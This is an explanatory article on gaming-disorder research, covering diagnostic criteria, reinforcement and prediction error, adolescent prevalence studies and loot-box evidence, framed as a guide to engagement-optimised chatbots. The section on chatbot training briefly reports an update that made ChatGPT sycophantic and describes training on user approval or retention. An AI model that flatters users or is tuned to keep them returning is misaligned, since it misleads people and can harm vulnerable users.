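# What gaming addiction research reveals about engagement-optimized conversational AI

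## Gaming disorder, reward learning and how chatbots are trained

Gaming disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis for people who have lost control over their video gaming and whose lives are worse as a result. The World Health Organization (WHO) added it to its catalogue of diseases in 2019, more than three decades after the first reports of students who seemed unable to stop playing. Some researchers have since studied whether design features such as unpredictable rewards make people play more than they otherwise would, and whether the extra play harms them. The same questions now arise about chatbots. Companies train chatbots partly on what people like, and can also adjust them so that people use them more or come back more often.

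### Two definitions of disordered gaming

WHO defines gaming disorder in ICD-11, the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three features: impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to gaming until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities, and continued or escalating gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's functioning, for instance in the family, at school or at work, and must normally have lasted at least 12 months. The full entry, which the Rouen University Hospital reproduces in CISMeF's *Gaming disorder*, is slightly wider. It accepts marked distress in place of impairment, and it allows a diagnosis before 12 months if the symptoms are severe and the person meets every other requirement.

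The criteria do not include hours of play. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) stress in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* that frequent gaming alone should not lead to a diagnosis. A teenager who plays six hours a day through the summer holidays and stops without trouble when term begins does not have gaming disorder.

The American counterpart, "internet gaming disorder", is older and more tentative. The American Psychiatric Association included it in DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, in 2013, in a section for conditions that need further research. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine criteria within a year, plus significant impairment or distress. Despite the name, the games don't have to involve other people.

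| DSM-5 criterion | Nearest requirement in ICD-11 |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with games | No direct counterpart |
| Withdrawal: sadness, anxiety or irritability when unable to play | None |
| Tolerance: needing more and more time in games | None |
| Failed attempts to cut down or stop | Impaired control |
| Loss of interest in other activities | Increasing priority given to gaming |
| Continued play despite knowing of the problems | Continuation despite negative consequences |
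| Deceiving others about the amount of play | None |
| Playing to escape a bad mood | None |
| Risking or losing a relationship, job or education | Part of the impairment requirement |

The DSM-5 criteria are looser than ICD-11's, mainly because any five of its nine meet the threshold. That makes 126 possible sets of exactly five, and two people with the same diagnosis may have only one criterion in common. Nagata, Helmer and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, report this variety as a major criticism of the American approach, though they add that most DSM-5 diagnoses share it. Someone who has never failed to cut down could still qualify through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape, if they also had distress. ICD-11 requires a person to show all three of its features.

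Healthy enthusiasts can also easily meet several of the nine criteria. For *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (2021), 29 specialists rated the criteria over three rounds and judged that tolerance and escape cannot distinguish problematic gaming from ordinary gaming. Busch, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiology of adolescent gaming disorder*, likewise class deception and withdrawal as peripheral. The number of people who meet the criteria can differ several-fold depending on the manual. *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* cites a Korean sample of high-risk adolescents in which 32.4% met the DSM-5 criteria and 6.4% met the ICD-11 criteria. Musetti and colleagues attribute ICD-11's higher threshold mainly to its emphasis on impairment. On paper that difference is small, since both manuals accept distress as an alternative to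 impairment. The stricter ICD-11 criteria can also miss people with milder symptoms who might benefit from treatment.

Many studies use neither diagnosis and measure "problematic use", meaning use that causes trouble in a person's life whether or not it amounts to a disorder. Rates of problematic use are often confused with rates of gaming disorder.

Critics also dispute whether the diagnosis names a separate condition. They hold that problematic gaming is often a way of coping with an earlier problem, such as depression or anxiety. Nagata and colleagues answer that psychiatric conditions commonly occur together, and that a way of coping can itself become a disorder. If the critics are right about most cases, redesigning the game would leave the original problem in place, although a game could still make a bad way of coping harder to give up.

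### Reinforcement and prediction error

The criteria describe a person's state, but not how a game could help bring it about. The usual explanation starts with reinforcement, which is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Reinforcement is positive when it adds something welcome, such as a coin for defeating a monster, and negative when it removes something unpleasant. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning* gives the example of a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. A lonely student who opens a game and feels less lonely is also getting negative reinforcement, and this is the pattern behind the DSM-5 criterion about escape. Negative reinforcement is different from punishment, which makes a behaviour less frequent, though people often confuse the two.

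A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which actions earn a reward. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied these schedules with rats that pressed levers and pigeons that pecked at disks. In a game, a continuous schedule gives the player a coin for every monster defeated. A fixed-ratio schedule gives one for every tenth monster, and a variable-ratio schedule gives one after an unpredictable number of monsters that averages ten. Interval schedules depend on time. A gift that becomes available every 24 hours follows a fixed interval, and one that becomes available at unpredictable times follows a variable interval. In the standard account, which OpenStax summarizes, variable-ratio schedules produce fast, steady responses with hardly any pause. Fixed-ratio schedules also produce fast responses, but the animal pauses after each reward. Interval schedules produce slower responses.

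When the rewards stop altogether, the behaviour eventually fades, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction is slowest after a variable-ratio schedule, perhaps partly because players take longer to notice that the rewards have stopped. A player used to getting a coin for every tenth monster knows something has changed as soon as the tenth one yields nothing. If each monster instead has a one-in-ten chance of dropping a coin, any ten monsters in a row will all yield nothing 35% of the time, and any twenty 12% of the time, so a long run without coins could still be bad luck.

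"Variable reward" is a broader term than "variable-ratio schedule" and covers any reward whose timing or size the person cannot predict. A loot box, a game item whose contents the software draws at random, may contain a reward every time it is opened, with only the reward's value varying.

None of this explains how harm arises. A schedule can produce a lot of lever pressing or play without impairing control or damaging a person's life. The OpenStax chapter does attribute gambling's addictiveness to the variable-ratio schedule, but it also explains that this is hard to prove because nobody can ethically assign people at random to become problem gamblers. Researchers who study games or chatbots face the same obstacle. They can test experimentally how a feature affects behaviour over minutes or weeks, but they rely mostly on observation to study lasting harm.

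Reinforcement describes what happens to behaviour. Prediction error is an account of the learning underneath:

prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a player expects 10 coins from a treasure chest and finds 30. The prediction error is +20, and the player's expectation rises. If it moves halfway towards each new result, the player expects 20 coins next time, finds 30 again, and the error is +10; after that it is +5. Once the player fully expects 30 coins, the error is zero and there is nothing left to learn, though the player may enjoy the coins as much as ever. An empty chest would now give an error of −30. If the chest instead holds either nothing or 60 coins, with equal chances, the average is still 30, but every opening is a surprise and the errors never settle at zero. This is the main theoretical reason to think that unpredictable rewards might keep their hold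 on people longer than predictable ones.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea of prediction errors to animal experiments in the 1960s. Once rats had learned that one signal predicted an outcome, they learned nothing about a second signal added alongside it, because the outcome no longer surprised them. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that many of the brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fire more when a reward is unexpected, do not change their firing when the animal fully expects it, and fire less when an expected reward does not come. Popular writing about "dopamine hits" goes back to this work. Researchers broadly agree that prediction errors drive learning, but Dudhabhate and Costa describe an intense, unsettled argument over what dopamine signals, since some dopamine cells do not follow the pattern and dopamine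 also takes part in learning without any reward. The behavioural evidence on games and chatbots does not depend on how that argument is resolved.

### How a chatbot is made

Engineers use the same vocabulary of reward for chatbots, which can be confusing because the learner is different. In chatbot training the model learns from rewards that people supply, whereas in a game the player learns from rewards that the game gives. The chatbot's reward is a number that a program uses to adjust the model. Whether the resulting replies reinforce anything in the user is a separate question.

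Chatbot training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue a text but converses poorly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a strong pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a presidential order and the rights of plant breeders. After pretraining, engineers train the model on examples of good answers, which teaches it to respond to a request and stop.

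Then come human preferences. People see two replies to the same message and choose the better one, and developers collect a large number of such choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. From the choices they train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

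probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. If reply A scores one point higher, about 73% of people would choose it, and if it scores two points higher, about 88% would. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. The scores therefore predict which reply someone will pick, usually right after reading it, and the formula does not include how the person fares afterwards.

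Developers can use the reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In best-of-N selection, developers leave the chatbot unchanged. It writes several replies to each message, say four, and the service shows the user only the one with the highest score. Both methods steer the conversation towards replies that the reward model scores highly, so flaws in the scores affect what the user sees.

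A reward model's scores depend on the data used to train it. The choices may come from paid raters with written guidelines, or from users who press thumbs up or thumbs down. A developer could also train a reward model to predict whether the user will send another message. The company Chai has run experiments with signals of that kind on its companion chatbots, which people use mainly for company and role play. "Training on user approval" here means adjusting a chatbot towards replies that people rate highly or prefer. Training on retention differs because a person may dislike a reply and still come back.

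Approval is rarely the only training signal. Lambert treats learning from preferences as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where replies are rewarded for being correct. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, says the company weighs whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights shape the resulting model, and a company can increase the weight on approval.

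### How games and chatbots earn money

Free-to-play games earn money from advertisements and from optional purchases such as costumes, extra lives, in-game currency or loot boxes. Many players never buy anything, and those who leave can neither buy anything nor see advertisements, so income depends on keeping people playing. Chatbot companies commonly offer a free version and sell a monthly subscription to a better one, which customers keep only while they have a reason to renew. Some also show advertisements, and many charge businesses by the amount of use.

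An extra hour of play costs a game company very little, but every chatbot reply uses computing power, so a heavy user on a flat subscription can cost a chatbot company more than the user pays. The company therefore has good reason to want subscribers to renew each month, but less reason to want long conversations unless it charges per message or earns money from advertising.

Game and chatbot companies both track engagement and retention. Engagement is measured use, such as minutes per day or messages per session. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given number of days. If 1,000 people install an app and 400 of them open it the next day, its one-day retention is 40%. Companies often compare two versions of a product in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. OpenAI says it runs these tests before a release and looks at thumbs-up and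 thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Engagement optimization means adjusting a product or model to increase these figures, so tracking them alone does not qualify. A company may track retention only to catch faulty releases, use it to choose between finished versions, or train the model on it directly. Each of these uses gives retention more influence over what users encounter than the one before. In all three, retention is an ambiguous measure, because a user who returns daily for homework help raises it exactly as much as one who returns daily because they feel unable to stop.

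A game's design causes harm only if a feature changes how people play and that change harms some of them. With a chatbot, training on approval or retention must first produce the feature, because much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training and nobody designs each reply. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the next, and evidence about games does not establish the same step for chatbots. The question is therefore which steps have been shown for games and which would also have to hold for chatbots.

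## Heavy play and gaming disorder in adolescents

In a hypothetical example, a 16-year-old girl plays an online strategy game for 30 hours a week. She sleeps enough, does well at school, plays mostly with friends she also sees in person, and doesn't mind missing a weekend of play when her family goes away. A boy in her class plays for 12 hours a week, mostly after midnight on school nights. He is failing two subjects, has dropped out of his football team, and has deleted the game three times and reinstalled it within days. This has gone on for more than a year. Under the ICD-11 criteria, the boy very likely has gaming disorder and the girl does not, although she plays two and a half times as much.

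Her hours still matter somewhat, because if playing thirty hours a week began to cut into her sleep, she could be at risk while still feeling fine. ICD-11 has a separate category, hazardous gaming, for play that may harm the player or other people but falls short of the disorder. Long hours and loss of control also often occur together, so researchers who measure only hours can easily mistake the effects of loss of control for the effects of long hours.

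Willinger, Wunderl and Stieger (2026), in *The tug-of-war between engagement and dysregulation*, measured daily playing time and symptoms of internet gaming disorder in 3,854 Austrian adolescents aged 12 to 16, who also took computerized ability tests. Playing time and symptoms correlated at 0.59, so they shared about 35% of their variation. Adolescents with more symptoms did worse in all five areas tested: reasoning, visual-spatial ability, verbal ability, numerical ability and long-term memory. Among adolescents with equal symptoms, those who played longer did slightly better in some of these areas.

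Heavy players also tend to have more symptoms, so the second result does not mean that they do better overall. Dolan (2026) explains in *Heavy video gaming is not linked to cognitive harm in teens* that the two links would cancel out in a study that did not separate them, and gaming would seem unrelated to ability. The researchers tested everyone only once, so they can't tell whether gaming changed anyone's abilities. Pupils who reason well may choose complicated games, and pupils who already struggle may find it harder to stop. The study also relied on the adolescents' own estimates of their hours, drew mainly on pupils in vocational education, and did not measure sleep or depression, either of which could affect both gaming and test scores. Karl Landsteiner University's own account of the work, *Gaming* (2026), presents hours as a poor warning sign and does not recommend longer play.

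### How common gaming disorder is

In an overview of 51 reviews, Nagata and colleagues estimate that 6–10% of adolescents and young adults worldwide have gaming disorder or internet gaming disorder. *Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared nine meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and found a median estimate of 6.2%, with the middle half of the estimates between 4.25% and 8.3%. The median counts every meta-analysis equally, whatever its size or quality, so it summarizes the published estimates but is not a better estimate.

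An older meta-analysis of 53 studies estimated the prevalence of gaming disorder at 3.05%. Including only the studies with stricter sampling lowered the estimate to 1.96%, which suggests that loose sampling inflates the rate. But Nagata and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.19% to 17.12% for the lower estimate, so the stricter studies are compatible with almost any of the other estimates.

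Single studies differ far more. One review of school samples found rates from 0.8% to 30.4%. Some of that variation must reflect real differences between places and years, but much of it comes from whom the researchers asked and how. Poon and colleagues collected the comparisons that at least two meta-analyses had made:

| Comparison | Median of the higher estimates | Median of the lower estimates |
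|---|---|---|
| Sex | Males, 10.2% | Females, 4.2% |
| Who took part | Gamers only, 8.2% | General population, 3.1% |
| Region | Asia, 5.1% | Europe, 2.7% |
| Questionnaire | DSM-5 tools, 6.5% | IGDS9-SF, a nine-item scale, 4.5% |

Each row draws on a different set of meta-analyses, so the figures are only comparable within a row. The sex difference is the best supported, since all three meta-analyses that examined it found a significantly higher rate in males. Only one meta-analysis found a significant difference between Asia and Europe. The rate is higher among gamers than in the general population partly because the general population includes people who don't play. If 600 of 1,000 adolescents play games and 30 have the disorder, the rate is 3% of adolescents but 5% of gamers. Recruiting through gaming forums can also widen the gap, because it attracts people who play a lot.

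The choice of cut-off can matter even more. In *Psychopathology and Gaming Disorder in Adolescents*, Falcione and Weber (2025) gave a six-item questionnaire to 4,289 young Americans over three years. A suggested cut-off put 13% at high risk at ages 11 to 12, 30% a year later and 28% the year after that. It's hard to believe that more than a quarter of 13-year-old gamers have a psychiatric disorder. Many probably agreed with statements about thinking about games a lot or playing to forget their problems without having a disorder. In *Internet gaming disorder scale*, a comparison of nationally representative samples from 12 European countries, only 34% of 43,918 adolescents reported none of the nine DSM-5 symptoms in the past year.

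### What a positive questionnaire result means

Nearly all of these figures come from questionnaires that people fill in themselves, without an interview by a clinician. Even a good questionnaire will greatly overstate the rate of an uncommon condition. Suppose that 3% of adolescents have gaming disorder and that a questionnaire has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, meaning that 90% of those with the disorder score positive and 95% of those without it score negative. If 10,000 adolescents fill it in:

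- 300 have the disorder, and 270 of them score positive.
- 9,700 do not have it, and 5% of them, or 485, score positive anyway.
- Of the 755 positive results, 270 are correct, which is about 36%.

A survey that reported the share of positive results as the rate would find 7.6%, about two and a half times the true 3% and within the 6–10% that Nagata and colleagues report. A population with a true rate of 3% can therefore have a published rate of 7.6%. The accuracy figures are only illustrative, so this example does not prove that the worldwide estimate is too high by this much. Even if nobody in the population had the disorder, a survey using this questionnaire would still find a rate of 5%.

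The share of positive results that are correct depends mostly on specificity. If specificity rose to 99%, there would be 97 false positives instead of 485, and about 74% of the positive results would be correct. In a clinic where 30% of the patients have the disorder, about 89% of the original questionnaire's positive results would be correct. The questionnaire can therefore be useful to a psychiatrist but misleading in a school-wide survey, unless somebody interviews the pupils who score positive.

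### Six years of German data

Busch and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the rate changes over time. They surveyed 3,358 German adolescents between 2019 and 2024, using a panel chosen and weighted to represent the population and a questionnaire based on the stricter ICD-11 criteria. Adolescents counted as cases if they passed separate cut-offs for symptoms, such as loss of control, and for negative consequences, and reported that the problems had been frequent or prolonged over the past 12 months.

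By this measure, 2.9% had gaming disorder in 2019, 6.5% in 2023 and 3.9% in 2024. Among boys, the rate rose from 4.0% to 8.0% in 2023, then fell to 5.2%. Among girls, it rose from 1.7% to 3.4% in the first year of the pandemic and reached 6.1% in 2022, the same as the boys' rate that year, before falling. School closures, isolation and looser rules at home are plausible reasons for the rise, but they explain the girls' figures better than the boys', which peaked long after schools reopened. Busch and colleagues suggest that changes in the games industry, such as more personalization and earlier access to devices, may also have contributed, but the survey did not test this.

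About half of the participants took part more than once, so the researchers could see who crossed the threshold for the disorder. Between the first two surveys, 1.7% of those without the disorder developed it. The figure rose to 3.9% later in the pandemic and was 2.6% between the last two surveys. Of those who already had the disorder, 36% still had it at the second survey, around 31% over the next few intervals and 23% over the last one. The surveys were six or twelve months apart, so these are not yearly rates. Busch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found higher persistence, 43–45% after a year.

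The figures suggest that most adolescents with gaming disorder get better within a year, and Busch and colleagues read them as a sign that many recover on their own. But measurement error could produce much the same pattern. If the 10,000 adolescents in the screening example filled in the questionnaire again, with nobody's condition changed and errors falling on people at random each time, 243 of the 270 correct positives would score positive again, and so would about 24 of the 485 false ones. Only 267 of the original 755 positives, or 35%, would score positive both times, even though every true case had persisted. The German questionnaire must have a lower false-positive rate than the example's 5%, which could not have yielded a result of 2.9%. Real errors also tend to recur in the same people. So error probably doesn't account for all of the apparent recovery, but nobody can say how much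 is real without repeated clinical interviews.

After adjustment for the other factors, boys had 1.78 times girls' odds of developing the disorder. Adolescents who were younger, had less education, were under more stress or played longer were also more likely to develop it. Hours of play therefore help predict who will lose control, though they do not define the disorder. Stress, long hours and less education were also associated with the disorder persisting, but sex and age were not. The stress findings are the least certain because the four-item stress scale had poor reliability.

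Other work has linked attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to gaming addiction. In *ADHD and gaming addiction in adolescents*, children with an ADHD diagnosis scored about 19% higher on a gaming-addiction questionnaire, a smaller difference than earlier studies had found. The reviews that Nagata and colleagues summarize also link gaming addiction to starting young, being bullied, and cold or controlling parenting.

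### Whether distress or gaming comes first

Adolescents with gaming disorder tend to sleep worse and to have more depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts than their peers. Reviews consistently find these associations, but most of the studies they draw on questioned people only once, so they can't show whether gaming leads to depression, depression leads to gaming, or something else, such as bullying, causes both.

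To find out which comes first, researchers question the same people repeatedly and fit what they call a cross-lagged model. In simplified form it consists of two equations:

gaming symptoms next year = a × gaming symptoms now + b × distress now

distress next year = c × distress now + d × gaming symptoms now

If b is positive, then of two adolescents with the same gaming symptoms today, the more distressed one will tend to have more gaming symptoms next year. If d is positive, then of two equally distressed adolescents, the one with more gaming symptoms today will tend to be more distressed next year.

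Falcione and Weber found that distress predicted later gaming symptoms, but gaming symptoms did not significantly predict later distress. Their measure of distress combined parents' reports of depression, anxiety, ADHD, social problems and conduct problems, and the model also controlled for impulsivity, family conflict, bullying and bad life events. Over the first year, an adolescent one standard deviation higher on distress ended up 0.03 standard deviations higher on gaming symptoms, which is a small effect even for this kind of model by the paper's benchmarks. The result makes it less likely that gaming disorder is a major cause of distress at ages 11 to 14, but it leaves most of the variation in gaming symptoms unexplained.

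Other studies have found effects in the opposite direction. In *A longitudinal study on psychosocial causes and consequences of internet gaming disorder* (2019), Wartberg, Kriston and colleagues surveyed 1,095 German adolescents, each with a parent, and reached 985 of the pairs again a year later. Hyperactivity and low self-esteem predicted later gaming disorder, and gaming disorder predicted later emotional distress. A 2026 study described in McGill University's *Researchers say promoting mental health requires looking beyond screen time* also found that problematic gaming predicted later mental health symptoms, after adjusting for earlier symptoms and family factors. The studies that Falcione and Weber summarize have mixed results too. One early study found that worsening gaming symptoms preceded depression and anxiety, but it did not account for problems the children already had. Several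 larger studies that did account for them found that depression and anxiety more reliably came first, and at least one found effects in both directions.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method. A standard cross-lagged model compares adolescents with one another, so a lasting, unmeasured difference between them can look like an effect. A newer version compares each adolescent with their own usual level, which comes closer to showing what happens when one person's gaming gets worse. Falcione and Weber tried both versions and based their conclusions on the standard one, partly because their question was about differences between people. Surveys a year apart can also miss effects that build up and fade within weeks. Overall, the evidence suggests that distress is a cause of gaming disorder, and that the disorder itself does some further harm in at least some adolescents.

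*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) followed about 4,300 American children from around the age of ten and grouped them by how their answers to questions about addictive use changed over the years. Children with persistently high scores for video games were more likely to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour than those with low scores. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict either outcome.

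This supports the distinction between hours and loss of control, but it does not show that games made anyone suicidal. The researchers measured addictive use up to the same visit at which they recorded suicidal thoughts and behaviour, so the distress could have come first. More than 40% of the children were in the high group for games, far more than any plausible rate of gaming disorder, so the study describes a common tendency, and a diagnosis would cover only the extreme cases.

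### What happens when people play more

None of these studies changed how much anyone played. The closest thing to an experiment comes from Japan, where consoles were so scarce during the pandemic that shops sold them by lottery. In *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared people who won the right to buy a Nintendo Switch or a PlayStation 5 with people who entered and lost. Because chance decided who won, the two groups should have been alike in everything else, including how distressed they were beforehand.

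Owning a console, and playing more as a result, reduced psychological distress and raised life satisfaction by between 0.1 and 0.6 standard deviations, depending on the console and the measure. Adolescents benefited more than average from one console and less than average from the other. This is much stronger evidence about cause than any of the surveys provide, and it contradicts the idea that video games are generally bad for people. But the participants all wanted a console, most of them were adults, and the comparison took place while there was little else to do.

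The lottery study also provides little evidence about gaming disorder, because an average can hide harm to a minority of players. Suppose that a console improves the well-being of 97% of players by 0.2 standard deviations and worsens that of the other 3% by a full standard deviation. The average effect is still a gain of 0.16 standard deviations. To detect such harm, a study would have to measure loss of control directly and include enough people prone to it.

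The surveys also relied on people's estimates of their own hours, which tend to be inaccurate. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), by Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, instead used playing times logged by the publishers of seven games, and surveyed nearly 39,000 adult players three times over six weeks. Changes in playing time had almost no effect on later well-being, nor did well-being on later playing time. The players' reasons for playing mattered more. Those who played because they wanted to felt better, and those who felt they had to play felt worse. Each person's log covered only one game, few of the players invited took part, and six weeks is a short time for a problem to develop. Still, the finding fits the Austrian and American results, which also tied poor outcomes to compulsion rather than hours.

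### The dispute over the diagnosis

These results bear on the objection that gaming disorder is often a way of coping with an earlier problem. The objection is stronger if distress usually comes first. A boy who plays after midnight may have become depressed months before his grades fell. A gaming diagnosis could lead his parents and doctor to take away the one thing that makes him feel better while the depression goes untreated. Critics also worry that an official disorder lends authority to a moral panic about games and stigmatizes the many adolescents who simply play a lot.

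Nagata and colleagues, who are mostly paediatric researchers, reply that for some young people the problem is persistent and does real damage, and that talk of moral panic risks playing down their experience. They argue that a diagnosis exists to set a threshold, so that ordinary play does not count as an illness. This is a good answer when a clinician applies the threshold to one patient, and it would protect the girl who plays for 30 hours from a diagnosis. It is less convincing as a defence of the research, because many studies count everyone who passes a questionnaire cut-off as a case. The critics have in mind results like the high-risk groups of 28–30% in Falcione and Weber's sample.

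Treatment results might help settle whether the gaming is only a symptom of something else, because if it were, treating it should achieve little. Nagata and colleagues find the strongest evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. One meta-analysis in their overview reports a large reduction in adolescents' symptoms that was still significant three months later. Another, which also covered other non-drug treatments, found a smaller effect in adolescents (0.45 standard deviations) than in young adults (1.14). But one review found that medication reduced gaming symptoms in adolescents who also had ADHD, which gives the critics some support.

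Many of the treatment studies had no control group, which is a serious weakness because the condition often disappears between one survey and the next. If only a third of untreated adolescents would still score above the cut-off a year later, a therapy that did nothing would seem to cure the other two thirds. A trial that randomly assigned depressed adolescents with gaming disorder to treatment for either the depression or the gaming, and tracked both problems, would test the coping explanation much more directly.

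## Variable rewards in games and the evidence from loot boxes

Surveys of gaming disorder treat gaming as one activity, so they can't show whether any particular feature of a game does harm. Researchers who study single features have concentrated on the loot box, a box whose contents the player sees only after opening it. It might contain a costume, a character or a stronger weapon. Players earn some boxes by playing and buy others, often for less than $3 each. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* (Siste, King and colleagues, 2025) covers 289 publications on the overlap between gaming and gambling, 105 of which deal with loot boxes. *Loot box consumption by adolescents pre- and post- pandemic lockdown* (DeCamp and Daly, 2023) estimates that 24.9% of American pupils aged 13 to 14 used loot boxes in 2019 and 31.6% in 2022.

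### The odds of getting a rare item

Suppose each box has a 1% chance of containing a particular rare character, whatever the earlier boxes held. Then:

chance of still not having the character after n openings = 0.99^n

Players who keep opening boxes until they get the character need 100 openings on average. The median is only 69, because a minority of players need far more and pull the average up. After 100 openings, 37% of players still don't have the character, and after 300, about 5% still don't. If a box costs $2, players spend $200 on average to get the character, and about one in twenty spends more than $600.

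Since the odds never change, a player who has failed 99 times is no more likely to get the character from the next box than a player opening their first. East, Sauer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Associations between alcohol consumption and spending on gambling like mechanisms* that players who mistakenly think a win is due may keep buying boxes in quick succession, much as gamblers chase their losses.

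Some games keep count of failures. Du and Wolfe (2026), in *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk*, describe this arrangement in gacha games, mobile games of Japanese origin in which players draw characters at random. A "pity system" guarantees a prize after a set number of unsuccessful draws. Suppose that the hundredth box is certain to contain the character if the first 99 did not:

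| Boxes opened | Players still without the character, constant 1% chance | Players still without it, guarantee at the 100th box |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 61% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 99 | 37% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% |
| 300 | 5% | 0% |

The guarantee cuts the average from 100 openings to about 63, and nobody pays more than $200. But it also gives players a good reason to continue after a losing run. With a constant chance, someone who has failed 80 times has an 18% chance of getting the character in the next 20 boxes. The counter makes success within those 20 boxes certain, so players who feel that a win is due are right, which makes it harder for them to stop partway.

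The two designs also produce different prediction errors. Let the character be worth 100 points to the player and everything else nothing. With a constant chance, a player who has learned the odds expects 1 point from each box:

error when the character appears = 100 − 1 = +99

error when it does not = 0 − 1 = −1

Over many boxes these errors average zero, because 99 small disappointments cancel one large surprise, but the tenth win is still as surprising as the first. With the counter, a player who reaches the hundredth box fully expects the character, so its arrival produces no error.

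In the laboratory study *Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses*, Larche, Chini and colleagues (2019) found that rare items excited players more than common ones and gave them a stronger urge to open another box. This is to be expected if large positive prediction errors drive the behaviour. But rare items are usually also the most desirable, so the players may have been responding to the item's value rather than to surprise. Feeling an urge to open another box also doesn't mean a player would pay for it.

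### What laboratory experiments show

Critics of loot boxes often start with Skinner's animals, which responded quickly on variable-ratio schedules and were slow to stop after the rewards ended. The slowness to stop carries over to people fairly well. In experiments going back to the 1950s, people who had won on only some pulls of a slot machine's lever kept pulling longer after the payouts ended than people who had won every time. Response rates carry over less reliably, because people also act on what they have been told, or have guessed, about how the rewards are scheduled.

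Loot boxes differ from these experiments in important ways. Game companies don't normally stop the rewards, so resistance to extinction mainly helps explain why players persist through a long losing run. A pigeon only has to peck and can't get the food directly, whereas a player spends money or hard-won coins, may know the odds, and can often buy other items directly. Finding out whether randomness makes people buy more under those conditions requires experiments that offer the same rewards with and without it.

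D'Amico, Drummond and colleagues (2022), in *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems*, came close to that design. They had 153 adults play a candy-matching game for 20 minutes. A third of them could spend coins earned in the game on a box containing one of three aids, chosen at random. Another third could buy the same aids at the same price but saw what they were getting, and the rest could not buy any. Afterwards everyone took a test of risk-taking in which each pump of a virtual balloon earned tokens but might burst the balloon and lose them.

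Players in both reward groups bought 12 aids on average and used four. Risk-taking was also similar. The data were about 11 times as likely if random rewards had no effect on risk-taking as if they increased it relative to visible rewards. So a short spell with random rewards doesn't seem to make people generally more reckless. Such an effect would have been one way for loot boxes to lead to gambling.

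The experiment provides much less evidence about heavy buyers. The coins were easy to earn and had no cash value, a precaution to protect anyone with a gambling problem. Only two participants scored in the highest-risk category for gambling. Twenty minutes is also too short for anyone to become attached to a game or its characters. And the groups differed in more than randomness, because players who could see the aids could also choose between them.

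The appeal of uncertain rewards depends on the choice people face. In *Gamblified digital product offerings*, Adam, Roethke and Benlian (2021) asked 159 people to choose between a cheaper and a more expensive loot box. More of them chose the expensive box when its reward was certain than when it was uncertain, and a recent loss strengthened the effect. But Adam and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people put more effort, time and money into pursuing uncertain rewards than certain ones. In other experiments, people opened more boxes when the sound effects were richer, and were willing to pay more when the odds were hidden.

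### Loot boxes and gambling problems

Most research on harm concerns gambling, because loot box buyers stake money on chance and some countries, such as Belgium, treat paid boxes as gambling. *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* (Garea, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling. Another review, *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), found a correlation of 0.27. The gambling questionnaires behind these figures include questions about betting more than one can afford and borrowing money to gamble, so they measure gambling problems and not just the habit of betting.

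A correlation of 0.26 means the two measures share about 7% of their variation. The correlation is too consistent to dismiss, but loot boxes may not be what causes gambling problems. People who already have a gambling problem may find loot boxes especially attractive, or may overspend on everything in a game, including loot boxes.

Overspending on everything is the easier of these explanations to test. If it were correct, spending on items with known contents should be linked to gambling problems about as strongly as spending on loot boxes. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that the link with loot box spending accounted for about 5.4% of the variation, and the link with other purchases for 0.4%. Wealth doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. According to *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress*,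 people at the highest risk of gambling harm often spend more on loot boxes than low-risk people with higher incomes.

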